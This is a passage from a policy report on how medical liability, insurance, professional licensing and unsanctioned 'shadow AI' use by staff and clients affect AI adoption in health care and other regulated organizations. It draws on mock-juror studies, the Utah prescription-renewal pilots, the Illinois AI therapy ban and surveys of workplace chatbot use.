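The same team later found that mock jurors were less likely to blame a radiologist who had read the scan before seeing the AI's result, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Of 282 jurors, nearly 75% decided against a radiologist who read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it. Only 53% decided against one who read it both before and after seeing the AI's result, even though that radiologist missed the bleed both times. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, said that radiologists have strong incentives not to disagree with AI. They may order more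 tests to be safe, which makes patients anxious and raises costs for everyone.

Mock jurors are only a rough guide to real lawsuits. They heard no competing experts, and most malpractice claims settle before a jury hears them. Price, Gerke and Cohen questioned how much weight to give such experiments in *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability* (2021). But the parties settle partly based on what they think a jury would do, so jurors' opinions can affect settlements too.

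### What approval adds to a hospital's exposure

A hospital that refuses to approve AI can still be liable for its staff's use of it. American hospitals are generally liable for negligence by their employees in the course of their work. A nurse who relies on a chatbot to care for a patient is probably still doing the hospital's work, even if the hospital forbade the chatbot. Many doctors are independent contractors, but a hospital may be liable for their negligence too if it led patients to believe that the doctors were its employees.

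A hospital that approves an AI system can face additional claims from patients that it chose the system carelessly, never tested it or failed to keep it up to date. *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) describes an Atlanta hospital sued for allegedly harming patients by not updating the software on a surgical microscope. For some tools, a hospital cannot rely on a regulator's checks. AI note-takers, for instance, do not count as regulated medical devices in the United States, according to *Liability Risks of Ambient Clinical Workflows with Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

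These extra claims could lead a hospital to reject a system that makes patients safer. Suppose negligence injures 90 of its patients a year and the hospital pays for a third of the cases, or 30, while doctors and manufacturers pay for the rest. An AI system would cut the injuries to 54, but the hospital would pay for two-thirds of them, or 36, because it chose the system. If approving a system doubles a hospital's share of liability, the hospital saves on claims only when injuries fall by more than half.

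It is less clear how often fear of liability holds organizations back. Mello and Guha reviewed 803 court cases and found only 51 decisions worth studying on physical injuries from AI or other software, some of them outside medicine. They think fear of liability can make organizations too cautious, but they did not measure its effect. Hundreds of hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis model despite the risk of lawsuits.

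### Vendors and insurers

Companies that sell AI try to leave responsibility with their customers. In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems*, a 2023 case that Mello and Guha describe, heart-screening software classified a young adult with a family history of heart defects as "normal", and the patient died weeks later. The court let the claim against the physicians go to trial, on the argument that they should have questioned the result or reached the right answer themselves. It dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because the licence gave physicians the final decision.

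Vendors typically try to disclaim responsibility for their systems' responses to users' prompts, according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care*. The KevinMD opinion piece *Clinical AI liability lands on you, not the vendor* (2026) argues that vendors whose contracts leave all the risk on clinicians' licences will lose the most careful clinicians as customers.

A hospital can negotiate with an AI developer over who is liable for errors. Mello and Guha suggest contracts in which the developer pays for errors in the model's output and the hospital pays for errors that come from misusing it. They also noted that hospitals had the stronger bargaining position in 2024 because so many developers wanted them as customers. A doctor with a personal ChatGPT account can't negotiate the terms. Users have to agree that they rely on its output at their "sole risk", according to *Shadow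 AI in Consumer Health*.

Insurers have also started to withdraw from covering AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurance policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. These define the term as any trained model that can create content or responses, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, so they apply to chatbots. Even incidental use of AI may trigger an exclusion, according to Lathrop GPM's *The AI Coverage Gap*.

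Verisk wrote these exclusions for general liability policies, whereas misdiagnosis claims usually fall under separate malpractice cover. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reports that AI exclusions are spreading through policies for professional mistakes too. But according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), nobody knew in July 2026 which insurers would use the exclusions, how broadly, or in which kinds of policy. It is therefore too early to say that they have slowed hospitals' adoption of AI.

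Such an exclusion applies to losses that arise out of AI, and Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over that phrase. A hospital could lose cover because of a chatbot it never approved. It can try to negotiate the exclusion away or buy special cover, but only for tools it knows its staff are using. The law firm Fenwick compares AI insurance to cyber insurance, and if the two develop in the same way, special cover may become easier to find.

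### The clinician who records nothing

A doctor who asks a chatbot about a patient and leaves it out of the chart creates much less evidence than a hospital that approves a tool. Suppose each of a hospital's 400 doctors consults AI 2,000 times a year, one consultation in 1,000 leads to an injury, and one injured patient in 20 sues. That makes 40 lawsuits a year. If the hospital approved the tool and keeps records, AI can come up in all of them. If the doctors used AI secretly and lawyers find out one time in four, it comes up in only ten, and the average doctor faces such a lawsuit once in 40 years. These invented numbers illustrate why a risk that worries a hospital's lawyers may hardly affect a doctor's decision to ask one question.

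None of the experiments tested concealment directly. Bernstein's results suggest when it would pay. If a chatbot spots a brain bleed that the doctor then dismisses, a jury that knows this sides with the patient nearly 75% of the time, compared with about 56% if it never hears of the AI. Assume the worst for the doctor, that a jury which discovers the concealment always sides with the patient. Hiding the chatbot's answer still lowers the chance of losing as long as

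0.56 × (1 − d) + d < 0.75,

where d is the chance of discovery. That holds whenever d is below about 43%. A doctor whose chatbot agreed has less reason to hide it, because jurors were slightly more lenient when the AI had made the same mistake. Doctors thus have a legal incentive to record agreement and omit disagreement, which is the opposite of what a hospital needs in order to learn from errors.

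The calculation applies a result about radiology software to chatbots, and it leaves out everything except the verdict. In American lawsuits, discovery lets each side demand documents and question witnesses under oath. If the patient's lawyer asks about AI, the doctor has to admit using it or lie, and the chatbot account may hold a dated copy of the doctor's question. Jurors were fairly forgiving of unusual treatment when an AI system had recommended it, but a doctor who hid the recommendation cannot easily use it as a defence later.

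Doctors also risk discipline for sharing patients' data or for poor care. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, cites an opinion article by Sokol reporting that Britain's General Medical Council has received referrals about doctors' misuse of AI. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against England's health service, has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. A doctor whose own insurance policy excludes AI might have to pay a claim personally. *Navigating AI in Mental Health Care and Psychotherapy* recommends that clinicians check for such exclusions.

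*Legal and Ethical Challenges in Integrating AI Into Clinical Practice* reports that physicians who sought legal advice about AI were worried about negligence claims and complaints to their regulators. But doctors who ask a lawyer first are probably not the ones who would use a chatbot secretly. Although nobody has measured the difference, liability probably restrains approved use more than unapproved use, because it depends on evidence that approval creates and that is missing when use is secret.

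### When not using AI becomes negligent

Because the law favors customary practice, liability could eventually discourage delay in adopting AI. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, using medical AI is not yet customary, and failing to use it is not yet negligent. Once most competent doctors use AI to check a certain kind of scan, expert witnesses will testify that they do, and a doctor who did not may fall below the standard of care. This change would probably happen one task at a time, though professional guidelines and regulators' approval could speed it up.

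Two of the eight cases in the table would then change. A doctor who rejected correct but unusual advice could become liable, and a doctor who followed incorrect but unusual advice could have a defence. The defence will probably come first, because American courts often protect doctors who follow a "respectable minority" of the profession. Doctors who keep to older methods may therefore avoid liability for years after most of their colleagues have changed.

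Mello and Guha note that older clinical decision support software has helped health care organizations prevent injuries and malpractice claims, so courts may eventually treat a refusal to adopt such tools as harmful. Fear of lawsuits would then push hospitals to adopt AI rather than delay it.

Unsanctioned use could both speed up this change and hide it. Doctors who consult chatbots privately help to make the practice common, but expert witnesses can testify only about practice they know of. Hundreds of thousands of American clinicians are known to have used OpenEvidence. Even so, a court would need to believe that a competent doctor would consult a chatbot, not only that many doctors do.

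The legal scholars Michael Froomkin and Ian Kerr and the computer scientist Joelle Pineau have warned that the reversal could go too far. If doctors are afraid to overrule AI, they may lose the skill to notice when it is wrong. This could be dangerous if a system gets less accurate as patients and treatments change. The "respectable minority" rule makes this loss of skill less likely because it lets some doctors keep working without AI.

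### Safe harbours

In November 2026 the American Medical Association, the largest group representing American physicians, called for federal and state safe harbour laws, according to *Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026). These laws would protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though they used it as intended. The association also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance. If a hospital requires physicians to use a product that then causes harm, the association wants the hospital to be responsible.

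Japan, by contrast, leaves the risk with the doctor. A 2018 health ministry notification treats AI as a tool and gives the physician final responsibility for the diagnosis, according to *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era*.

The proposal would protect the people the association represents, but it could also reduce unsanctioned use. A doctor using a hospital's diagnostic tool for its stated purpose would probably qualify for protection, while one using ChatGPT probably would not, since OpenAI tells users in its terms not to treat the output as a substitute for professional advice. Doctors would then have a legal reason to choose the approved tool.

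The proposal could also slow approval, because hospitals would take on more of the risk. A hospital could limit that risk by making a tool voluntary, though fewer doctors might then use it. A doctor protected from lawsuits also has less reason to check the AI's answer.

Legislators could reduce that last problem by limiting the safe harbour to doctors who record what the AI advised and why they followed or rejected it. *Augmentation or erosion?* already recommends keeping such a record. Making it a condition of the safe harbour would weaken the incentive to hide disagreement with the AI, since doctors who hid it would lose their protection.

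### Safe systems or cautious paperwork

Liability makes AI safer only if patients injured by an unsafe system can win their lawsuits, and they often can't. They usually have to show how and why the software went wrong, according to Mello and Guha, which is hard when even its developers cannot fully explain its output. In Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024), Mello concludes that a poor model nobody can understand will probably attract fewer lawsuits than a better one that is easy to explain. A hospital that cared only about lawsuits might therefore choose the worse model.

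Evidence of care also helps defendants in lawsuits, even if the care didn't prevent harm. The radiologist who read the scan twice persuaded many more jurors, despite missing the same bleed and causing the same harm. In PYMNTS's *Hospitals Can’t Outsource AI Accountability*, the health care lawyer Alaap Shah recommends that hospitals list their AI systems, train staff and document their controls. The aim is to prove that the organization "was not careless", since it cannot prove that failure was impossible.

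Some of this paperwork does protect patients. A hospital that records which version of a model it used can trace a fault, and a hospital that wants to tell a jury the model's error rate must first find out what it is. Contracts can also favour accurate systems. Digital Diagnostics, which makes an AI system for detecting diabetic eye disease, accepts liability for injuries the system causes and carries malpractice insurance. A company with an unreliable product could not afford to do this for long.

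At present, liability mostly encourages customary treatment and good record-keeping. It encourages safe systems only where someone measures the errors and the company that could fix them has to pay for them. For example, a hospital could have kept Epic's own accuracy figures for its sepsis model on file and looked careful in court, even though the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

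## How professional licensing slows AI, and what clients do instead

Under licensing laws, a state decides in advance who may do certain work, whereas liability penalizes bad work after it has hurt someone. A company that lets an AI system prescribe drugs can therefore break licensing laws even if every prescription is correct.

### How professions win control of work

The best-known theory of how professions gain this protection is in the sociologist Andrew Abbott's *The System of Professions* (1988). Abbott calls the link between a profession and its work "jurisdiction", which in practice is a recognized, often legally protected, exclusive claim to a kind of work. Professions compete for jurisdiction, so one often gains work at another's expense. For example, *The professions as an object of study* (2008) describes how psychiatrists and social workers struggled over the right to treat mentally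 ill patients.

In Abbott's account, professions claim tasks in the workplace, in public opinion and in law. In the workplace, people can take over a task by doing it, and assistants pick up much of what the professionals know. In public, a profession argues that a problem is the kind it understands best. In law, it asks for a licence that keeps others out. Workplaces change fastest and laws slowest, so a profession may keep its legal monopoly long after other people have started doing the work. Many contests end in compromise, such as one group working under another's supervision.

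Abbott also divides professional work into diagnosis, treatment and the inference that connects them. If a diagnosis leads almost automatically to a treatment, the work looks like following a rule, and outsiders can more easily claim it. *Generative AI, the threat of automation and the treatment/diagnosis link* (Carrigan, 2023) applies this part of the theory to AI.

AI would typically enter a profession as an assistant. For example, it drafts a letter and a doctor signs it, so the doctor keeps jurisdiction. Staff then rely on it for more of the reasoning, and the workplace changes before the law does. Next, a company argues publicly that some task is routine and no longer needs a professional, then asks the state to change or waive the rules. The profession replies that the task requires judgment.

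But clients can also bypass the workplace and ask a chatbot for advice at home, which doesn't require permission from an employer or a legislature. The social workers Abbott describes needed that permission to treat patients.

### Unauthorized practice and the Illinois therapy law

American states generally forbid people without a licence to practise law or medicine. In law, the rules usually distinguish information from advice. Anyone may publish a guide to divorce, but telling a particular client which claims to make is a lawyer's job. A chatbot blurs this distinction because it answers both kinds of question in the same way. In England, anyone may give most kinds of legal advice, and the law reserves only certain tasks, such as conducting litigation. A company could therefore sell an AI legal adviser in London that would be risky to sell in much of the United States.

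Illinois adopted a stricter rule for therapy in August 2025. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* bars anyone from providing or advertising therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. In Abbott's terms, the law makes AI subordinate to the therapist. Therapists may use it for scheduling, billing and keeping notes, but they need the client's written consent to use it in a session they record or transcribe. They may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients, detect clients' emotions or produce treatment plans without their review.

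The Act exempts public self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy. This exemption may cover a general chatbot, even if people use it as a therapist, but that is uncertain because the Act defines therapy broadly, as services "to diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental health. Still, a company can lower its legal risk by relabelling a product without changing what it does. A therapist who wants a client to practise with a chatbot between sessions, and who wants to read the conversations afterwards, cannot lower the risk this way.

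Illinois relies on complaints to find violations of its AI therapy ban, according to Particle's *Illinois Launches Complaint-Based Enforcement of AI Therapy Ban*, and people who like their chatbot have little reason to complain. The same news summary reports that Ash, an app that openly offered therapy, blocked users in Illinois while it waited for clearer rules. Nevada had already passed a similar ban, and Rinehart (2025), in *Illinois Bans AI Therapy. Questions about Enforcement Remain*, compares the two laws to a sign saying that only humans need apply for therapy jobs.

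### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah, by contrast, has allowed its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy since 2024 to waive state rules temporarily so that companies can test AI products. One of these companies, Doctronic, runs a health chatbot and wanted its AI to renew prescriptions. Under the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which officials and the company signed in October 2025, the state's licensing division will for 12 months not punish the company for unlicensed practice when its AI renews a prescription. Either side can end the arrangement at any time.

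Utah's AI prescription renewal service opened in January 2026 and covers about 190 drugs. According to Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026), a patient requests a renewal by uploading an identity document and a selfie and paying a $4 fee. The AI may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new prescription, change a treatment or handle controlled substances, and it must pass complicated cases to a physician.

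The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) describes three phases. In the first, a physician approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, a physician reviews renewals soon after the AI issues them. In the third, physicians check only a random sample.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board learned about Doctronic's prescription-renewal service after it had opened. In April, 11 of the board's 14 members asked for its immediate suspension. They wrote that "each refill requires reassessment and clinical decision-making" because doses may need adjusting and side effects may have appeared (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Doctronic had told the state that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. Abbott's theory predicts this kind of dispute over how much inference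 a task requires. Both sides could be right, since a renewal may need clinical judgment that a busy doctor doesn't exercise.

The state refused the next day. It pointed out that physicians were still checking every renewal and that the board's role was advisory.

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* report figures from the first five months as percentages, which work out roughly as follows.

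| What happened | Per 100 requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the first physician agreed | 66 |
| AI recommended renewal and only a second physician agreed | 4 |
| AI recommended renewal and neither physician agreed | 2 |
| AI passed the case on and the physician thought this was right | 19 |
| AI passed the case on and the physician thought this was too cautious | 9 |

These results are encouraging but limited. The sample was small, and the physicians worked for Doctronic. They also judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a side effect it hadn't asked about. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides prepared for the board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. That is a fair standard for comparing judgments, but two doctors who read the same incomplete interview will both lack the information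 it left out.

About three months into the pilot, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a user could exploit deliberately. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases. In August the pilot was still in its first phase, and the state had started an independent evaluation.

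Utah set a stricter standard for its second pilot, in which a company called Legion renews psychiatric prescriptions. Physicians must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's 91% agreement rate would have fallen short if measured the same way, as would the 97% it reached when either physician's approval counted. However, a system with a true agreement rate of 97% would still have about a one-in-eight chance of passing the first stage by luck.

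In autumn 2026 Utah went beyond renewals and allowed Nolla Health's AI to issue first prescriptions for acne creams and other topical treatments (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). A physician must approve prescriptions in advance for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI prescribes on its own and a physician reviews its decisions each day. After that, physicians check a weekly sample. When Utah had approved only renewals, Michelle Mello of Stanford warned that approving one use of AI often leads quickly to a much larger role than anyone had planned (Stanford Law School, *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*).

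Utah's waivers alone may not make these services legal. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own laws but not federal ones. If the software counts as a medical device, it may need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Doctronic's executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had asked for that permission, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

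A permanent licence could eventually replace the waivers. Legislators in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services. One option in Utah's slides would treat an AI system somewhat like a new doctor. The FDA would evaluate its training, the state would monitor its "digital residency", and the licensing division would handle continuing enforcement.

### Sedasys

A profession can keep its work even after losing a legal argument. Sedasys, a machine made by Johnson & Johnson's Ethicon unit, gave patients the powerful sedative propofol during colonoscopies and similar examinations of the upper digestive tract. Doctors could use it without an anaesthesiologist.

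An advisory panel recommended the Sedasys sedation machine in May 2009, but the FDA at first rejected it and asked for data comparing it with anaesthesiologists. Johnson & Johnson complained that the agency had never mentioned such a comparison before, according to *Johnson & Johnson and FDA Clash Over Rejection of Sedative* in Becker's ASC Review. The FDA eventually approved Sedasys for light to moderate sedation of adults who were healthy or had only mild disease (FDA, 2013). It went on sale in October 2014, and Johnson & Johnson withdrew it in March 2016.

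The American Society of Anesthesiologists had objected to the machine, telling the FDA that there was too little safety data, that the machine was limited in how it measured oxygen and carbon dioxide, and that it could not prevent or manage loss of consciousness, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device*. These objections were serious because propofol can stop a patient's breathing. After approval, in May 2015, Ethicon began a recall in the most serious class, according to ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS*. Ethicon's study of how staff responded to the machine's alarms ended after only 51 patients, too few to reveal rare failures.

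Anaesthesiologists also had money at stake, since the machine was meant to make their presence unnecessary. A month after the machine's withdrawal, *Anesthesia Use for Colonoscopy Attracts New Scrutiny* (Ready, 2016) reported that research had linked anaesthesia during colonoscopy to added risk and cost. A patient could therefore be worse off with an anaesthesiologist than with lighter sedation, even if the anaesthesiologist was better than the machine at handling an emergency.

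Weak sales were the immediate problem. Only "a handful of facilities" used Sedasys, according to AORN's *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System*, and the company said it wanted to concentrate on other devices. It was restructuring its whole medical device business at the time. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Case study* gives lack of demand as the root cause, and includes in this both the anaesthesiologists' opposition and the small number of procedures for which the machine could be used. A clinic that still needed anaesthesiologists for its sicker patients probably saved little by buying a machine for the others.

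The evidence does not show how many sales Sedasys lost because of the opposition. People who cite it as a good machine that a profession killed to protect its income leave out the recall and the narrow approval. But the FDA thought the machine safe enough to sell after four years of further scrutiny, which anyone who calls its failure a victory for safety has to explain.

### Protection for patients and for incomes

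The best argument for licensing is that patients often can't judge the service they are buying. If an AI system renews a patient's blood-pressure prescription, the patient will usually feel the same whether the decision was careful or careless. A licence guarantees that a practitioner has had some training. The practitioner can also lose it over a bad decision, which matters when a patient's injury is too small or too hard to prove for a lawsuit. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that medicine is about "judgment, context, and accountability" as well as getting the right answer.

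Utah's agreement with Doctronic gives up some of that accountability. Each renewal still carries a doctor's name, but the state promises not to discipline a doctor who only lends their name and has no direct contact with the patient. Injured patients can still sue, and Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI. But according to TechTarget, Mello finds the contract unclear about the company's responsibility for prescribing errors. An insurance payment also does not stop a careless prescriber from practising.

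Licensing also raises the price of routine work and protects the income of those allowed to do it. Doctronic charges $39 for a video visit with one of its physicians, nearly ten times its fee for an AI renewal. According to its proposal, at least some areas in all but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care doctors. A patient in one of those areas who can't use the AI may run out of medicine. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States result from people not taking their medication, and that difficulty getting prescriptions accounts for about 30% of the problem. The 30% figure overstates what the AI could fix, because it includes patients who can't afford the drugs.

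A profession's financial interest does not make its safety objections wrong. In Utah, the consumer group Public Citizen (2026), which has no such interest, shared those objections and backed the board's call for a suspension. The proof professionals would accept is more revealing than their motives. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, does not oppose AI prescribing but wants the systems to meet standards as rigorous as those for human doctors. A company could try to meet that demand. A profession that insists a human must always decide, however well the system performs, is defending its jurisdiction, and no test result could satisfy it.

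### Clients who go straight to a chatbot

Licensing laws restrict only the people who offer a service, so a patient can describe a rash to a chatbot, and a tenant can ask one to draft a reply to an eviction notice, without breaking any rule. Bypass means using an AI system in a way that avoids the institution's checks. Employees do this by using an unapproved chatbot at work, and clients do it by never going to the institution. Client bypass is harder to oversee. A doctor who secretly consults a chatbot can at least use their training to recognize some of its bad answers, but most patients don't have that training.

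Doctronic told Utah that its free, anonymous chatbot had handled more than 14 million chats since September 2023 and served tens of thousands of people a day. The 14 million figure counts chats rather than people, and it comes from a company seeking favourable treatment from the state. The pilot agreement provides for physicians to check the first 250 patients' renewals, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), but it does not cover the free chatbot. A patient can therefore ask the chatbot whether to stop taking a drug without any of the pilot's safeguards, which apply only when the patient asks for a renewal.

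The law firm Taft's *New Illinois Law Restricts AI Use in Therapy Sessions* cites an April 2025 *Harvard Business Review* study that ranked therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI. The ranking does not show how many people use AI this way, and much companionship is not something a therapist would provide. It is even less clear how many people take legal questions to a chatbot.

Clients use chatbots because they can get a free answer at midnight instead of paying a fee, waiting and sometimes driving a long way. People who commented on Utah's pilot mentioned round-the-clock availability, immediate answers and support in several languages. These comments are anecdotal and concern renewals, but a general chatbot has the same advantages.

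It is much harder to find out whether clients end up better off. Doctronic compared its AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care video consultations. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. But these patients all went on to see a clinician, so the study cannot show what happened to people who stopped at the chatbot's answer, with no clinician to correct its mistakes. Nobody follows up an anonymous chat, so the company cannot tell from its records whether the chatbot wrongly reassured someone or spared them an unnecessary visit.

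This also makes it hard to know what happens when a state restricts a professional AI product. When Ash blocked its users in Illinois, they could look for a human therapist, open a general chatbot or go without help. The law did not add therapists or lower their prices, so people who had chosen the app because they could not afford a therapist probably did not switch to one. By contrast, patients could not sedate themselves at home, so when the Sedasys machine disappeared, they still had a professional looking after them.

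Suppose, for illustration, that a therapy app harms two in every 100 users, a general chatbot harms four and a human therapist harms one. If all the app's users switch to one of the other two after a ban, harm falls only if more than two-thirds of them choose the therapist. But the general chatbot may not be worse than the app. General models beat specialist tools in the NYU Langone test, and if that holds for therapy, people who switch to a general chatbot may get equally good answers.

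A state can require a specialist product to pass difficult cases to a human, report its errors every month and tell users where to complain, as Utah did with Doctronic. It can't easily attach those conditions to the millions of conversations people have with general chatbots. Strict rules for professional products may therefore leave clients using the AI that licensing boards are least able to monitor.

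Researchers could study the Illinois ban on AI therapy to find out what people use instead. They could survey former users of the blocked apps, then compare changes in therapy appointments and chatbot use in Illinois with those in a neighbouring state that has no ban. If appointments rose by about as much as app use fell, the ban would have moved people to professionals. If appointments stayed flat while more people used general chatbots for emotional support, the ban would mostly have moved people to other software.

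## Whether delay causes unsanctioned use and approved tools end it

If delay causes unsanctioned use, such use should be more common in organizations that are slow to approve an AI tool than in similar organizations that approve one quickly. It should also fall when a slow organization offers a good tool. Researchers could test both predictions, but hardly anyone has collected the data.

A good test would follow the same staff before and after their hospital approved a chatbot, and compare them with staff at hospitals still waiting for one. Suppose personal chatbot use falls from 40% of staff to 25% at the hospitals that approve the tool and rises from 40% to 45% at the others. The best estimate is then that the tool reduced use by 20 percentage points, because use would probably have risen by five points without it. The researchers would have to ask staff about chatbot use on their phones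 as well as monitor the hospitals' networks, or a move from work computers to phones would look like a success. A large hospital could run a similar test by randomly choosing which departments get the tool first.

Employers differ enough to make such comparisons possible. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied records of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version sold to organizations, up to March 2026 and found that companies varied widely in how fast and how broadly they adopted it. But records of an approved product cannot show what else staff used. Most of the available evidence comes from interviews, one-off surveys and security companies' traffic counts.

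### Infrastructure operators in Australia

The most detailed study of unsanctioned AI use in slow, heavily regulated organizations comes from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Between December 2025 and April 2026, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues interviewed 32 executives, managers and specialists at 27 critical infrastructure operators for *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026). Ten of the operators were in water and sewerage, ten in energy and seven in communications.

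Interviewees at 26 of the 27 operators reported unsanctioned use, and one interviewee guessed that 80% or 90% of people did it. Staff mostly used public chatbots to draft documents, summarize reports, look up regulations and help with code. A few built their own systems for searching internal documents and told the IT department only when they wanted to share the systems. Nobody reported a major incident or any unsanctioned agents.

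The one operator that reported no unsanctioned use had blocked unapproved AI tools early and comprehensively. This counts against the common claim that blocking never works. But the interviewee could report only what the operator had observed, and the operator couldn't tell from a block on company equipment whether employees were using AI tools on their phones.

Many of the interviewees' explanations fit the bypass argument, that staff go around an institution because it is slow. One said that a company working in five-year planning cycles was "not nimble enough" to take advantage of new technology. Another worked to a four-year regulatory cycle and could miss an opportunity by not anticipating the investment early enough. Approved tools cost money, while public ones were often free. Some approved tools couldn't handle the data staff needed to analyse, and one operator still had databases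 from the 1980s. Some managers knowingly tolerated public chatbots until they could provide a replacement.

Staff were using unsanctioned tools before the approved ones arrived and continued afterwards. One interviewee blamed inertia, since people were already used to ChatGPT when the policies came in. Others said the approved tool, usually Microsoft Copilot, lacked functions or was harder to get. The interviews do not show which reason mattered most. If it was inertia, delay does lasting damage, because staff form habits that a later approval does not undo. But approving the same weak tool two years earlier would have achieved little if the main reason was missing functions.

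Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues identify three ways in which operators lose assurance, meaning the ability to show that their systems are under control:

- **Boundary bypass.** An employee pastes company material into a public chatbot, and the data leaves the systems that the operator monitors.
- **Unassessed capability expansion.** A vendor adds AI to approved software, or staff use an approved tool for something nobody has assessed. In one interviewee's example, AI could work out a colleague's pay without breaking any access rule.
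- **Governance circumvention.** Administrators and other technical staff install tools or run models themselves, without approval or logs, so nobody can later reconstruct what the AI did.

A good approved chatbot gives staff less reason to paste material into a public one. But it does nothing about AI that vendors add to other software, and staff can still use the approved chatbot for purposes nobody has assessed.

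The study is a weak test of the bypass argument. It rests on managers' accounts, and the researchers collected no usage logs of their own. Managers may not know what their staff do, and a manager who wants a budget for Copilot has a reason to exaggerate unsanctioned use. The researchers also chose not to count how many interviewees named each cause, so the study cannot rank the causes. Above all, nearly every operator had unsanctioned use, with or without an approved tool, which leaves almost nothing to compare. A study comparing slow and fast operators would need to measure how much unsanctioned use each one had.

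### Other reasons for using unapproved tools

Staff also use unapproved AI for reasons that are not obviously related to delay. In the Wolters Kluwer survey of American health professionals, half of those who had used unapproved tools said they did so for a faster workflow, according to eMarketer. About a third said they had no approved tool or the approved one lacked the functions they wanted. These figures come from only about 90 people.

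Delay could explain more than a third of the use. A nurse who says they wanted to write notes faster has given a reason for using AI at all, not for choosing an unapproved tool, and might have used an approved chatbot if the hospital had offered one. Curiosity is more likely to be a separate cause. Among doctors and other providers, it ranked slightly above better functionality in Wolters Kluwer's results, and a doctor who is curious about the newest model will stay curious after the hospital approves an older one.

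Better outside models can draw staff away from an approved tool. If a hospital takes a year to approve each new version, its staff will spend much of that year comparing the approved version with a better one on their phones. Delay is still part of the cause, but the hospital has to approve updates quickly as well as the original tool.

**Unclear rules** are an easier problem to fix, because a hospital can tell its staff what they may paste into a chatbot long before it buys one. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, 30% of administrators helped develop AI policy, compared with 9% of providers, yet only 17% of administrators knew the main policies, compared with 29% of providers. An IBM study cited in *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) found that only 37% of organizations had policies to manage AI or detect unsanctioned use.

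Executives can weaken a rule by getting an exemption from it. In 2025 Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting director of the American cybersecurity agency CISA, asked for permission to use ChatGPT while the Department of Homeland Security blocked it for most employees. TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* reports that Gottumukkala then uploaded documents marked "for official use only", which set off several automated warnings. CISA told MeriTalk that the department had granted permission and that the use was "short-term and limited". Gottumukkala's access to ChatGPT was therefore approved, though uploading those documents may not have been. Employees who are still blocked may reasonably conclude that the ban is not really about safety. Several of the Australian interviewees described a milder version, in which staff took their leaders' enthusiasm for AI as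 permission to experiment.

**Features that vendors switch on** look unrelated to delay, because nobody is waiting for them. But slow review makes them more common. On average,

unreviewed features in use = new features per month × months needed to review each one.

If vendors add four AI features a month to a hospital's software and each review takes six months, staff will have about 24 unreviewed features at any time. With two-week reviews, they would have about two. The hospital could also ask vendors to leave new features off until it has reviewed them, which would remove the problem without faster reviews.

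### What Danish employers changed

Employers can influence how many of their staff use AI, but this is different from influencing how many use it without approval. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) analysed a late-2024 survey of 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces, comparing people in the same occupation and adjusting for age, gender and experience. The workers were in 11 occupations well suited to chatbots, including teachers, office clerks and legal professionals.

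Where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, 41% of workers had used one at work, and 7% did so every day. The share who had ever used one was 57% where employers only provided a chatbot, 69% where they only provided training and 76% where they only encouraged use. Where employers did all three, 93% had used one, and 28% did so every day.

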